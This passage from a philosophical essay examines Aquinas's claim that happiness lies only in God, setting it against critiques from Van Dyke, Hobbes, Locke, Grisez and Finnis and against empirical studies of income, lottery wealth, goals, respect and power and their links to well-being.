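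But a limited mind has only a limited grasp of an infinite object, so we might expect it to want a better grasp. Aquinas says that human beings and angels see God but never comprehend him as he comprehends himself. He also says that some of the blessed are happier than others because they are better disposed to enjoy God. In his view, the less happy don't want more because they already have the infinite good itself, and differ from the others only in how fully they share in it.

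One could picture the blessed as full cups of different sizes. But if a small cup can be full, a defender of created goods may ask why a finite good could not fill a finite creature. Aquinas would have to reply that creatures may differ in how well they grasp an infinite object, but that no creature with an intellect can rest in a finite one. This reply relies on the claim in step 3 that only universal good can satisfy the will, so it removes an objection to that claim without giving a new reason to believe it.

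### How people attain God, and whether they remain human

Because Aquinas has identified happiness with an activity of the intellect, he describes attaining God as a kind of knowledge. The sciences cannot provide it, since they begin from the senses and can go only as far as knowledge of sensible things leads. Knowing the angels would not be enough either, because they too have truth only by participation. In question 3, article 8, he argues that a person who knows from created things that God exists, but not what God is, still has more to learn, like a man who has seen an eclipse but does not know its cause. He concludes that perfect happiness is the vision of God's essence.

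No creature can achieve this by its natural powers. God has to unite his essence to the human intellect and strengthen the intellect so that it can see him. *Aquinas on Human Happiness and the Natural Desire for God* calls this a paradox, because human beings have a natural desire that they cannot fulfil naturally. Aquinas does not think this counts against human nature. He says that a patient who can regain perfect health with medicine is in a better condition than one who can regain only partial health without it.

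Christina Van Dyke has a different worry about the same idea. In *Aquinas’s Shiny Happy People*, she argues that the vision of God is "less a fulfillment of human nature than a transcendence of that nature". In this life people reason step by step from what they see and hear, but in the vision the blessed contemplate God in a single, unchanging act to which the senses contribute nothing. They have no occasion to be brave or temperate, and they do not grow in knowledge or character.

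Their bodies have even less to do. Aquinas holds that a human being is a unity of soul and body, and says that God will raise the bodies of the blessed in perfect condition. But the blessed will not eat or have sex, and they will not need their senses to know God. Van Dyke compares such bodies to "glorious hood ornaments", and to a ladder that someone climbs and then covers in gold instead of using again. Trabbic suggests that a well-disposed body helps the intellect to work well. Van Dyke replies that a body which merely doesn't hinder the intellect does little to help it.

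Van Dyke traces the problem to Aquinas's view that the final end must satisfy every natural desire and that any change in a person's possession of it would be a loss. If she is right, the requirement that article 8 relies on also makes perfect happiness so unlike a human life. She does not accuse Aquinas of inconsistency.

Aquinas has a partial answer, because something of a person's earlier life carries over. The more the blessed love God, the more they enjoy him, and their love took shape on earth, though with the help of grace. He could also say that the blessed lose nothing by no longer having ordinary human activities, since God contains everything that was good in them. But cooking for friends or learning to be patient with a difficult child seems good partly because of what the person does, and it is hard to understand how anyone could have that good just by seeing God.

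## Does human life have one good that leaves nothing to be desired?

Aquinas's argument that only God can satisfy the will starts from the premise that happiness leaves nothing further to desire. He defends that premise in *Of Man's Last End*, the first question of the treatise, before he considers wealth, honor or any other candidate for happiness. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Practical Reason*, medieval thinkers generally shared his starting point, that practical reasoning always aims in some way at a final end, though they disagreed about how. Several later philosophers reject Aquinas's premise about happiness, including some who would agree with him that wealth and fame cannot constitute it.

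### Aquinas's case for a single final end

In articles 4 to 6, Aquinas argues that people have a final end, that nobody can have two at once, and that people want everything else for the sake of that end.

Aquinas begins with how one aim depends on another. Suppose a woman wants a plane ticket because she wants to visit her sister in Lisbon. The visit comes first in her planning, since without it she would have no reason to want the ticket, but the ticket comes first in her actions. Aquinas argues that neither order can go back forever. If she wanted nothing for itself, she would have no reason to want anything else, and if there were no first step, she would deliberate forever and never begin. He allows endless series whose members don't depend on one another in this way. Someone can want a thing, want to want it, and so on without limit, but the thing they are after stays the same.

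Article 5 gives three reasons why a person can have only one final end at a time. First, people want as their final end whatever they think will complete them, and a good that leaves them needing something else isn't complete. So nobody can want two separate things, each as a complete good. Second, Aquinas argues that wanting must start from something people want by nature, and that nature tends to one thing only. Third, he says that actions get their kind from their ends, and since everything people want belongs to one general class, that class must have a single final end.

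In article 6, Aquinas argues that people want each thing either as their complete good or as leading to it, because the beginning of anything is directed toward its completion. He applies this even to jokes and pure science, which people enjoy for their own sake. A joke gives the joker pleasure or rest, and knowledge is good for the scientist, so both belong to that person's complete good. People don't have to think about the final end all the time, just as a traveler doesn't think about the destination at every step.

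The second and third reasons in article 5 are weak. The legal philosopher John Finnis (1985), in *Practical Reasoning, Human Goods and the End of Man*, answers the second that human nature is one but complex. We know it through its various abilities and the goods they aim at, so a final end that suits it should be complex too. The third is weak because a shared kind doesn't imply a shared purpose. All the dishes on a menu are food, but it doesn't follow that one of them is the purpose of the rest. Aquinas's case therefore depends mainly on the idea of a complete good.

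### From many ends to one

Critics accuse Aristotle of concluding that all chains of human aims end in one place because each chain ends somewhere, and Aquinas's argument looks open to the same charge. The fallacy is to move from "for any x, there is some y" to "there is some y, such that for any x". The letters in a postbag each have an address, for example, but they need not all have the same one. Green (2015), in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift*, names Elizabeth Anscombe and Peter Geach among the accusers. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) criticizes the Aristotelian proof of a final end but accepts that there must be some chains of reasons if people act intentionally at all.

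Finnis thinks Aristotle makes no mistake here because the disputed sentence is conditional. Aristotle says that if there is one end for which we want all the others, it will be the highest good. He gives his reason for believing in such an end only later, when he says that people choose pleasure, honor and understanding partly for themselves and partly for the sake of a fully satisfactory life. Finnis admits that Aristotle asserts this without proving it, but thinks Aquinas supplies the missing argument, which is that however good a thing is, we can still ask whether having it would make everything fully satisfactory.

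Aquinas does not commit the fallacy either, since he gives separate arguments in article 5 for having only one final end. But he has a related problem, because article 4 shows at most that people want some things for their own sake, while in article 5 a final end is something a person wants as a complete good. A woman who plays cards because she likes cards has reached the end of a chain of reasons, but she doesn't expect cards to complete her life.

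Article 6 is meant to close this gap. Aquinas says that if the card player doesn't want the game as her complete good, she must want it as a beginning of that good. People do lay foundations as the beginning of a house, but an evening of cards is not obviously the beginning of anything. Finnis's question, whether one's life is fully satisfactory, is a better way to make the connection. The card player can ask it, and the answer may lead her to change her life. But being able to ask it doesn't show that she is aiming at a life in which the answer would be yes, since she may only want a better life than the one she has.

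### Desire that never comes to rest

Hobbes denies that human life has a final end to aim at, or that the greatest good described by the old moral philosophers exists. In *Of the Difference of Manners*, chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651), he writes that happiness in this life is “a continual progress of the desire, from one object to another”, in which getting one thing is only a step toward the next. It is not “the repose of a mind satisfied”. He thinks a person without desires could no more live than a person whose senses and imagination had stopped.

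He explains this by people's concern for the future. They want to enjoy things later as well as now, and they cannot be sure of keeping what they have without acquiring more. So they seek "power after power" until they die, even when they would be content with a moderate amount. A king who has secured his throne with laws at home and wars abroad then wants fame, ease, or admiration for some skill.

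Aquinas could accept much of this as a description of life on earth, since he too thinks nobody is completely satisfied here. Hobbes limits his claim to this life and mentions the joys of heaven in the same chapter. His comparison with someone whose senses have stopped doesn't count against heaven as Aquinas describes it, because the blessed actively see God and delight in him. They also wouldn't need to keep acquiring more to protect this good, because it cannot be lost.

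Hobbes does offer a real alternative for this life, however. A gardener may plan next year's beds while this year's roses are in flower, and she would probably be worse off if she ran out of plans. Aquinas would call her happiness imperfect because she still wants something, but Hobbes sees no reason to compare it with a state in which she would want nothing. New wants keep arising even in the “contented life” that he says everyone tries to obtain and secure, so that life is not a good that leaves nothing to desire, although it sounds like a final end.

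Hobbes's view weakens Aquinas's argument about power less than one might expect, because Hobbes himself describes power as a means to live well. A means is for the sake of something else, whether or not a person's aims ever come to an end.

### Differences of taste

John Locke agrees that everyone wants happiness but thinks that different things provide it. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), he says the ancient philosophers asked in vain whether the greatest good was riches, bodily pleasure, virtue or contemplation. They might as well have argued about whether "apples, plums, or nuts" taste best. For Locke, the greatest happiness consists in having whatever produces the greatest pleasure and being free of whatever causes pain, and this varies from person to person. He approves of the doctor who told a patient with sore eyes that wine was good for him if he enjoyed it more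 than seeing.

Aquinas's comparison with taste assumes that someone's taste is best. Locke replies in effect that no one's is, because whether food tastes pleasant depends on how it suits the person eating it. This makes sense if things are good because they please us, which Aquinas denies. In Locke's example of a doctor and a patient whose drinking harms his eyes, the doctor has no grounds to reproach the patient if he drinks until he goes blind and never regrets it. Aquinas would say that the patient has lost something good even if he doesn't miss it.

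Locke adds that people would be right to pursue whatever pleases them only if they had no prospect of a life after death. They would then be like insects, some of which enjoy flowers and others different food, until they cease to exist. But he believes in heaven and hell, and thinks this changes what people should choose. He also thinks people can spoil their own palates by choosing too hastily, and should train their tastes to match the real good and evil in things. These views bring him closer to Aquinas than his remark about fruit suggests.

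Locke's account of contentment is harder for Aquinas to accept. Locke says that “who is content is happy”, because someone who enjoys even one pleasure and feels no uneasiness does not miss the greater goods they lack. He regrets this because it leads people to neglect heaven. But if he is right, a limited good can quiet desire, at least for a time. Aquinas would have to say that such people are unhappy because they lack something they need, even though they want nothing more.

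### Fulfillment that can always grow

Grisez shares Aquinas's faith and agrees that people always act for some ultimate end, but he denies that this end has to satisfy them completely. In *Natural Law, God, Religion, and Human Fulfillment*, Grisez (2001) argues that human abilities incline people toward several basic goods, and that no single instance of any of them, not even friendship with God, can fulfill a person entirely. Everyone has to choose, for example, between marrying and committing to a life that rules out marriage. The richest fulfillment people can have is therefore “open ended and indeterminate”. A natural desire can be worth having even if nothing fully satisfies it, because it still leads people to whatever real fulfillment they achieve.

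In *The True Ultimate End of Human Beings* (2008), Grisez lists the basic goods as life and health, skillful work and play, knowledge and the experience of beauty, marriage and parenthood, and harmony with God, with other people and within oneself. He argues that the end everyone should aim at is "integral communal fulfillment," which combines the good of God with the flourishing of created persons in all these respects. Nobody can bring this about alone, but Grisez thinks people can still aim at it, just as someone who helps to eradicate a disease can aim at the health of everyone in the world while treating only a few patients. Christians hope for this fulfillment in the kingdom of God, where he expects the blessed to go on desiring and acting, and their joy to keep increasing.

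In *The Restless-Heart Blunder* (2005), Grisez gave a different argument for rejecting complete satisfaction. A seven-year-old must choose between a long-planned boat trip with her family and a last day with her best friend, who is moving to Australia. She wants each for its own sake, and she will never have the day she gives up. Grisez says most people learn from choices like this that they cannot satisfy all their desires. They can still wish for complete satisfaction, but they cannot aim at something they believe is impossible.

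This is a good objection to the claim that everyone aims to satisfy every particular desire they have ever had. Aquinas can reply that people aim at a good that would leave them no reason to regret the others, and the girl may one day stop regretting the boat trip. He tries to settle whether any good could do that for all of a person's losses with his account of God as the source of all goodness.

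### Can someone have two final ends?

Grisez's best-known criticism concerns article 5. If a final end must be completely satisfying, nobody can have two at once. He argues that people sometimes do have two, so a final end need not be completely satisfying. In 2001 he gave four examples:

- Joe, who is eleven, hopes to go to heaven and plays baseball for fun. It has never occurred to him to connect the two.
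- A politician lives for power and for sexual pleasure. He gives up his affairs only when exposure forces him to choose.
- Susan, a devout Christian, decides to live with a man who isn't free to marry her and to keep practicing her faith, hoping to repent later.
- People who love God sometimes knowingly commit venial sins, the minor sins that in Catholic teaching do not destroy that love as mortal sins do.

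Grisez suggests that Aquinas missed such ordinary cases because he was generalizing from his own unusual life. Aquinas went to live at the abbey of Monte Cassino before he was six, and he may have organized his life around God from his earliest choices. This explanation is speculative, and it matters only if the cases are in fact counterexamples.

Scott MacDonald (2001), in *Aquinas's Ultimate Ends*, replied that the single final end is, as Grisez quotes him, “something general and abstract”, namely happiness, or a life that is complete in goodness. The politician has two concrete aims, but he wants both as parts of a good life, so in this sense he has one final end. MacDonald cites Aquinas's distinction between the idea of a final end, which everyone shares, and the thing in which people expect to find it.

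Grisez answers from the text of article 5, where Aquinas supports his view with St. Paul's remark about people whose god is their belly. The pleasures of eating are a concrete end. Aquinas also discusses people who, according to Augustine, placed their final end in pleasure, repose, the gifts of nature and virtue. He replies that they regarded the four as one complete good, a reply that would be irrelevant if he meant only that everybody wants happiness in the abstract. He ends by comparing the final end of the whole human race with that of “this person”.

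Grisez's reading of article 5 is more convincing than MacDonald's, but question 2 may need only MacDonald's weaker claim. There Aquinas asks whether money or pleasure is the complete good, and the answer doesn't depend on whether a particular politician is pursuing one concrete thing or two. The argument requires only that happiness be complete, and MacDonald's abstract end is also complete. Grisez agrees with MacDonald that completeness follows from Aquinas's idea of a final end, but says the idea is mistaken because it assumes that human fulfillment can be perfect.

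W. H. Marshner, a third participant in the debate, distinguished the set of goods a person would find complete from the achievable arrangement, such as getting rich or getting to heaven, through which he or she expects to obtain them. He thought people can have only one such set at a time but can pursue several arrangements. Grisez replies that Aquinas draws no such distinction. When Aquinas separates money from the possession of money, he is describing two sides of a single aim, since a miser wants both at once. Even so, Marshner's distinction fits ordinary life well, since someone may hope to find the same security in both a marriage and a career.

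By 2008 Grisez still held to the fourth example but had given up the first three, because other participants had convinced him that Aquinas could explain them. Joe can take God and baseball together as his final end, innocently believing that God alone would not be enough. The politician's end is a set that includes power and pleasure, and Susan's includes God and her relationship.

### The argument from minor sins

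Aquinas holds that people who commit venial sins still have God as their final end, and that anyone who puts something else in God's place has committed a mortal sin. He therefore cannot say that venial sinners have a final end made up of God and something else. He says instead that they love the thing they sin for “habitually for God's sake, even if not actually”.

Grisez tests this with a woman named Miriam, who has built her life around her faith. She isn't thinking about God when she shops for groceries, but she shops to feed her family, and she chose family life for the sake of God's kingdom. In that sense she shops for God's sake. Then her twin sister has an emergency operation after a botched abortion and hides the cause from their mother, but tells Miriam the truth. When their mother writes to ask what happened, Miriam replies that she doesn't know. She believes this lie is a small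 sin, and she tells it to protect her relationship with her sister.

God may be Miriam's reason for the groceries, but he cannot be her reason for telling a lie she believes will displease him. Grisez concludes that in telling the lie she values the relationship “not only in itself but by itself”, so it is a second ultimate end alongside God.

Fulvio Di Blasi, in *Ultimate End, Human Freedom, and Beatitude* (2001), also read article 5 as being about the general idea of a final end. Grisez quotes him as saying that people who sin venially never stop thinking of God as their final end, but their search for happiness becomes disordered and they avoid admitting that they are going against God. Grisez objects that this assumes the point in dispute, because Miriam may well still think of God as her final end and also have another one.

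A defender of Aquinas might say that Miriam normally values her sister's trust for God's sake and has chosen a bad means of keeping it. Someone who takes a useless medicine is still acting for the sake of health. But that person believes the medicine works, whereas Miriam knows God would not want her to lie. The more aware she is of this, the harder it is to say she is lying for God's sake.

In his earlier book *Christian Moral Principles*, Grisez notes that theologians have long debated which final end people have when they commit venial sins. One view is that they have none, but this contradicts Aquinas's claim that people always act for a final end. Aquinas's theory seems to have a gap here, though the gap matters much less outside that theory. A dieter who eats a slice of cake may want both health and cake, and nobody has to explain how she eats it for the sake of her health.

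### What the saints still want

Grisez also objects that the saints in heaven, who already see God, still desire something. Catholics believe that Mary and the other saints pray for them, and nobody can sincerely ask for something without wanting it.

One could answer that they want these things for other people and want nothing more for themselves. Grisez replies that Aquinas said complete happiness leaves nothing to desire and made no exception for other people's good. In his 2005 lecture he adds that the distinction also fails because Mary wants to be a good mother to those she prays for and hopes to have them with her, so she wants something for herself too.

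Aquinas considers a similar case, the angels' joy over a repentant sinner. He calls this joy part of an "accidental reward", which can increase until the last judgment. Grisez thinks this does not remove the difficulty, because the angels must have wanted the sinner to repent. He makes the same objection to Aquinas's view that friends and a risen body add to the well-being of people who are already perfectly happy, arguing that nothing can add to perfect happiness.

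The best reply is that people can want things out of generosity without lacking anything they need. A retired teacher with a full life may still hope that her old pupils do well. This would save the claim that the blessed need nothing more for their own completion, but not the stronger claim that their desire is entirely at rest, because the teacher's hope is still a desire and may be disappointed. Aquinas could retreat to the weaker claim, but in article 8 he argues from the stronger one.

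Grisez finds further evidence in Aquinas's account of limbo, a state for children who die unbaptized without having sinned. These children know that God exists, and Aquinas thinks that anyone who knows this naturally wants to know what God is. They never find out, but Aquinas says they are not sad, because they do not know that happiness consists in seeing God, and they enjoy the goods proper to their nature. Grisez concludes that they do not need complete satisfaction. The example shows that someone can be at peace with an unsatisfied desire, though Aquinas could still say that these children lack the complete good without realizing it.

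### Happiness as a sum of goods

Aquinas considers in two places whether happiness could be money, honor and pleasure together, along with health, friends, knowledge and virtue, even if each is insufficient alone. In his reply about the people who named four final ends, he allows that someone can treat several goods as one complete good, so a final end doesn't have to be a single thing like money. In his reply about the universe in question 2, article 8, he says that the whole of creation is itself directed toward God, which implies that neither the sum of all created goods nor any smaller collection of them can be the final end.

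The second reply depends on God, but Aquinas could have given a simpler one. If a person could always wish for one more friend, as Pruss argues, the same is true of other goods, and a sum of goods that can always grow is never complete. Grisez accepts this and concludes that happiness does not have to be complete, whereas for Aquinas it shows that happiness is not a sum.

Finnis tries to show that the final end can be complete and still include many goods. He describes it as “integral human fulfilment, a manifold of goods”. In this life it is only an ideal for judging choices, but he believes God could make it real. He cites Aquinas's statements elsewhere that the virtues have several ends, that practical reasoning starts from several basic goods, and that justice and good judgment will still be virtues in heaven. Finnis therefore reads the statement that God is a person's whole good as shorthand.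 On his reading, God causes every other good and is enough for us to love, but he freely created other goods that are also worth loving.

Friendship is Finnis's best example. Friends each want the other to flourish for the other's own sake, so a friendship involves the good of two people, neither reducible to the other. If friendship belongs to complete happiness, that happiness has more than one part. Aquinas avoids this conclusion only by claiming that a single soul alone with God would still be happy, but Finnis points out that in the actual world we do have neighbors.

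People who give up the idea of a complete good can still say that some lives are better than others. A rich man without friends or education lacks important goods, even if no possible life contains every good. But people who hold this view cannot reject wealth simply because it leaves something to be desired, since they think every good does.

### What question 2 can do without

The table shows how far each argument in question 2 relies on a complete final good or on God. "No" means that someone who rejects the premise can still use the argument, though it may have other weaknesses. The last column gives the part of each argument that depends on neither premise.

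| Argument and article | Needs a complete final good? | Needs God? | What remains without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth is a means (1) | no | no | money is for what it can get |
| Honor is a sign of excellence (2) | no | no | the excellence matters more than the sign |
| Fame depends on an earlier good (3) | no | only for the contrast with God's knowledge | deserved fame requires something worth praising |
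| Power is a starting point (4) | no, only an aim beyond power | no | power is for what people do with it |
| People can use power badly (4) | yes | no | the value of power depends on its use |
| Bad people can have external goods (4) | yes | for one of its two defenses | these goods do not make anyone good |
| Other goods may be missing (4) | yes | no | a rich or famous person needs other things too |
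| External goods can harm their owner (4) | yes | no | they are not always good to have |
| External goods come from outside (4) | no, but it needs a natural direction toward happiness | no | they often depend on luck |
| Survival is not the final aim (5) | no, but it needs a good higher than human beings | not explicitly | people need something to live for |
| The body exists for the soul (5) | no | no | all of it, for those who accept his view of body and soul |
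| Delight follows from having a good (6) | no | no | many joys depend on some other good |
| The senses perceive only particular goods (6) | yes | no | thought has a wider range than the senses |
| The soul is incomplete until it acts (7) | no | no | abilities are for using |
| Goods of the soul are limited (7) | yes | no | virtue and knowledge do not include every good |
| No created good satisfies the will (8) | yes | no | every created good leaves out some others |
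| God alone satisfies the will (8) | yes | yes | nothing |

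## What studies of money, status and satisfaction show

Aquinas claims that people who have riches or other temporal goods come to look down on them and want something else. Whether happiness must be complete is a question for philosophers, but this claim is about how people react. Psychologists and economists have since studied many people with money, respect or power, and some of their results bear on the claim.

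### What a survey can test

Researchers could test whether these goods bring less satisfaction than people expected, whether the satisfaction fades, and whether people who have the goods go on wanting more. Each question would take a different study. To test the first, for example, researchers would have to ask people how satisfied they expect to be with a promotion, then ask how satisfied they are after they get it. Most of the studies below test the simpler question of whether people who have more of a good are more satisfied than people who have less.

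No survey can test Aquinas's main arguments about wealth, honor and power, because they don't depend on how people feel about these goods.

Some studies measure life satisfaction and others measure feelings such as joy or worry. Psychologists often combine the two and call the result well-being.

### Income

In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analyzed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey of Americans. Respondents answered yes or no when asked whether they had felt happy, worried or sad during much of the previous day. Good feelings became more common as income rose to about $75,000 a year, the midpoint of a bracket that ran from $60,000 to $90,000, and then leveled off. People's overall evaluations of their lives kept rising with income above that level.

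Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income*, found no such limit. He sent prompts to the smartphones of 33,391 employed American adults, usually three times a day for several weeks, asking them to rate how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Average ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of income, well beyond $200,000 a year, so each doubling of income went with about the same gain. The gap in feeling between people earning $100,000 and $200,000 was about as large as the gap between those earning $20,000 and $40,000.

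Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together to find out why they disagreed, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. They reanalyzed the smartphone data in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023), looking separately at the less happy and the happier people in each income bracket. The table shows how steeply happiness rose with the logarithm of income at four points in the lower part of the range.

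| Position in the happiness ranking | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile (among the least happy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 15th percentile | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 25th percentile | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 35th percentile | 1.26 | 1.21 |

Happiness did level off, but only for the least happy 15 to 20 percent. Killingsworth and his coauthors suggest that money may not relieve the troubles these people still have at high incomes, such as bereavement or clinical depression. Among the happiest people, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it. Kahneman and Deaton's 2010 study missed this because its questions in effect measured unhappiness. At high incomes people gave 89 percent of the possible happy answers, which left little room to tell a contented person from a very happy one.

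So for most people, higher income still goes with better feelings above $75,000, but the differences are small. The correlation between income and happiness in the smartphone data was 0.09, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The median person in a household on $250,000 a year was about five points happier, out of 100, than the median person on $15,000, or a little over one point for each doubling of income. If that pattern continued, which nobody has shown, someone on $250,000 would need about $70 million a year to gain another ten points. In the 2010 data, a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as whether it was the weekend, and less than a third as much as having a headache.

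Other researchers disagree about whether income has even a small effect on happiness. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* cites analyses of a large American survey and a German one in which income was unrelated to daily happiness. *Income raises human well-being indefinitely, but age consistently slashes it* claims the opposite in its title, but it also describes an analysis of worldwide Gallup data in which the benefits of more income stopped above a certain level.

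The relationship between income and happiness can't test whether money is the complete good, because a defender of Aquinas could claim support from either result. If happiness levels off as income rises, he can say that money can only do so much, and if happiness keeps rising, he can say that no amount of money is enough. The relationship is slightly more relevant to whether rich people are disappointed, and on average they don't seem to be more disappointed than anyone else. But these studies compare different people at different incomes, so they can't show what happens when one person becomes rich. Cheerful people may also find it easier to earn more.

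### Lottery winners

Lotteries help with this problem because chance decides who gets the money. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed a large sample of Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. They compared winners of large prizes with similar players, using a method of analysis they had committed to in advance. The winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the difference lasted for over a decade with no sign of shrinking.

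The Swedish result counts against the view that people soon get used to money. Anderson, Kraus and colleagues (2011) had written in *The Local Ladder Effect* that the joy of new money "wanes quickly", and they cited a 1978 study of lottery winners and accident victims for the idea that people adapt to their income. The Swedish result also counts against Aquinas, since a man who had come to despise his winnings would be unlikely to be more satisfied with his life because of them fifteen years later.

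However, Lindqvist and colleagues found that the winnings had significantly smaller effects on happiness and mental health than on life satisfaction. According to Stockholm University's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, they asked people to rate their happiness from 0 to 10 and to say how satisfied they were with their lives "all in all". They also asked about anxiety, sleep and concentration. When they looked at particular parts of life, the increase in overall satisfaction seemed to come largely from satisfaction with personal finances.

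Aquinas could accept that money improves people's finances. A winner who no longer worries about the rent has a real good, and he would expect her to be pleased with it. He might add that she can be satisfied with her life and still hope for a bigger house, which a question about satisfaction won't reveal. But this reply defends only the claim that people with money keep wanting things. The evidence from these winners doesn't support the claim that people with money learn to look down on it.

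Lottery winners may also be a poor test of Aquinas's argument. His warnings are aimed at people who have made money the goal of their lives, and someone can buy a lottery ticket without having done that.

### People who aim at money and fame

Psychologists working on self-determination theory have studied such people directly. According to this theory, people need to feel that they act freely, do things well and are close to others. Its supporters call personal growth, close relationships, helping the community and health intrinsic goals, because pursuing them tends to meet these needs. They call wealth, fame and an attractive image extrinsic goals. The division is fairly close to Aquinas's, though he would put health with the goods of the body.

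*The path taken* (Niemiec, Ryan and Deci, 2009) followed graduates of two American colleges. One year after graduation, 164 of them rated how important each goal was and how far they had attained it, and 147 answered again a year later. Those who cared more about a kind of goal were more likely to attain it. Attaining intrinsic goals went with higher well-being and less distress. In a model that included both kinds of goal, attaining extrinsic goals was unrelated to well-being (a coefficient of .00) and went with more distress (.38).

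The University of Rochester announced that progress toward money, looks or admiration "can actually make a person less happy", but the simple correlations from the second survey are less dramatic.

| What the graduates had attained | Life satisfaction | Positive feelings | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| wealth | .01 | .10 | .09 |
| fame | .20 | .33 | .00 |
| image | .24 | .31 | −.12 |
| close relationships | .52 | .40 | −.27 |
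| personal growth | .51 | .59 | −.31 |

Graduates who felt admired or attractive were somewhat more satisfied than others, and no more anxious. The distress appears only in comparisons between graduates who had done equally well on the intrinsic goals. Few of the graduates can have been rich or famous, since on a scale from 1 to 7 they rated their attainment of wealth at 2.3 and of fame at 2.2 on average. The study therefore offers little evidence about what a fortune does to people. But relationships and growth were much more closely associated with satisfaction than money was, as Aquinas would expect.

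Distress was more closely connected with wanting fame and image than with having them. Graduates who had valued them more in the first survey were more anxious and had more physical symptoms in the second, with correlations of a little over .20.

Bradshaw, Conigrave and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Side of the American Dream*, combined 105 studies of intrinsic and extrinsic goals, with 70,110 participants. People who cared more about intrinsic goals tended to have higher well-being (a correlation of .24). Caring about extrinsic goals was almost unrelated to well-being when the researchers pooled every way of scoring it (.02). But when extrinsic goals dominated a person's other goals, well-being tended to be lower (−.22) and distress higher (.23).

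Researchers measure the dominance of extrinsic goals by subtracting a person's average rating for all goals from their average for extrinsic goals. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of someone who rates wealth at 5, fame at 6 and image at 7, but growth at 4, relationships at 3, community at 4 and health at 3. The extrinsic average is 6 and the average for all seven goals is 4.57, so the score is 1.43. Someone who rated every goal at 6 would score zero, despite rating wealth higher than the first person did.

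This pattern closely fits Aquinas's view that money is harmless as an instrument and harmful as a person's main goal. But the score also goes up if people care less about their friends, even if they care no more about money, so the low well-being may come from caring less about friends. The direction of cause is uncertain too. Bradshaw and colleagues suggest that languishing people may turn to wealth and fame because the rich and famous look happy. And a correlation of −.22 accounts for only about 5 percent of the differences in well-being between people.

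They also suggest that such goals fail to satisfy because people quickly get used to what they have and begin to compare themselves with a richer or more popular group, so their expectations keep rising. A lawyer who was the richest person on her old street may feel poor after moving to a wealthier one. Aquinas similarly claims that people with money go on wanting, but he thinks this is because they discover how little money can do. The 105 studies measured goals and well-being, so they don't show which explanation is right or how often wants grow in this way.

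### Respect and power

Income is a poor measure of how other people regard someone, so Anderson and colleagues ran four studies of respect and admiration within groups whose members meet face to face, such as friends or coworkers.

- In 12 student groups with 80 members, they measured respect partly by asking members to rate one another. Students with more respect had higher well-being, while family income made no difference.
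- In an online survey of 315 Americans, respect predicted well-being better than income and education did, even after allowing for how outgoing people were.
- In an experiment, 228 people compared themselves with others at the top or bottom of a ladder. Those who thought about people whom nobody respects reported higher well-being than those who thought about people whom everybody respects. Comparing wealth, education and jobs had no such effect.
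- They surveyed 116 business students just before graduation and again nine months after it. Students who gained respect in moving from their class to their new workplace tended to gain in well-being too, and those who lost it tended to lose.

Most of these measures rely on people's own reports of how much others respect them, and cheerful people may overestimate that respect. The peer ratings in the student groups help with this problem, and the experiment suggests that feeling respected can improve people's mood, at least for a few minutes.

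Anderson and colleagues suggest that people may not get used to respect as they do to money. Nine months is too short to be sure, but if they are right, honor disappoints people less than Aquinas thinks. He could point out that in the online survey, the connection between respect and well-being mostly disappeared once the researchers allowed for how accepted people felt in their groups. Respect seems to be good for people largely because it comes with belonging, and Aquinas already says that happiness in this life requires friends.

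These findings don't affect the argument that honor is only a sign of excellence. The surveys measured whether people were respected, not whether they deserved to be, so a popular fraud would score well.

The evidence on power is similar. Kifer, Heller and colleagues (2013), in *The Good Life of the Powerful*, surveyed people about their power in general, at work, in romantic relationships and among friends, and then ran two experiments. People with more power had higher well-being, apparently because they felt freer to be themselves. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a review led by the management researcher Tyler Sabey, covers more than 400 studies and nearly 270,000 people, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business's *Why power makes people bolder* (2026). Powerful people felt more pride, happiness and gratitude, while people without power felt more fear and distress.

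Boethius's claim that power brings worry seems to be wrong as a general rule, though he was writing about kings, who had more reason to fear violence than a confident friend or a department manager does. The review gives more support to Aquinas's point that people can use power well or badly. It links power to helping others and speaking up, but also to aggression, reckless decisions and sexual harassment. Sabey compares power to caffeine because it strengthens whatever tendencies people already have.

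In the studies of graduates, respect and power, people who have respect or power are usually better off, and the ones who do badly are those who care a great deal about getting it. Aquinas did not predict this, because he thinks people are disappointed when they have these goods. Kifer and colleagues report that having power raises well-being but striving for it lowers well-being, and Anderson and colleagues suspect the same of status. Aquinas could answer that people who long for status have made it their goal, which is the mistake he warns against. But then the harm comes from how people love these goods, and his claim that the goods themselves disappoint people is still unsupported.

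### Rich and poor countries

A survey that measures only satisfaction will miss much of what Aquinas means by a complete good. *The Global Flourishing Study* covers happiness and life satisfaction, but also health, meaning, character, close relationships, and financial and material stability. Its researchers, led by Tyler VanderWeele of Harvard and Byron Johnson of Baylor, are surveying over 200,000 people in 22 countries and plan to return to them every year for five years.

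Indonesia ranked first in the study for overall flourishing, followed by Mexico and the Philippines (Deseret News, 2025). The Templeton Religion Trust (2023), one of the study's funders, says that middle-income countries like these often score higher on meaning and relationships than many wealthier ones. This fits Aquinas's argument that people can have wealth and still lack other goods they need.

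Comparing countries doesn't show that money damages friendship or meaning, because Indonesia differs from richer countries in its families, religion and customs as well as its income, and people in different cultures may use a rating scale differently. Within Indonesia, better-off people may score higher on every measure, including friendship and meaning. To learn how money affects these, researchers would have to compare people within each country and follow them as their finances change, which the yearly surveys may eventually allow.

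The trust also reports that people who take part in religious services tend to flourish more, even in secular countries. This isn't evidence for Aquinas's conclusion that happiness lies in God, because churchgoers get company, routine and help in a crisis as well as worship, and because his claim concerns seeing God after death, which surveys can't measure.

### Can any survey count against Aquinas?

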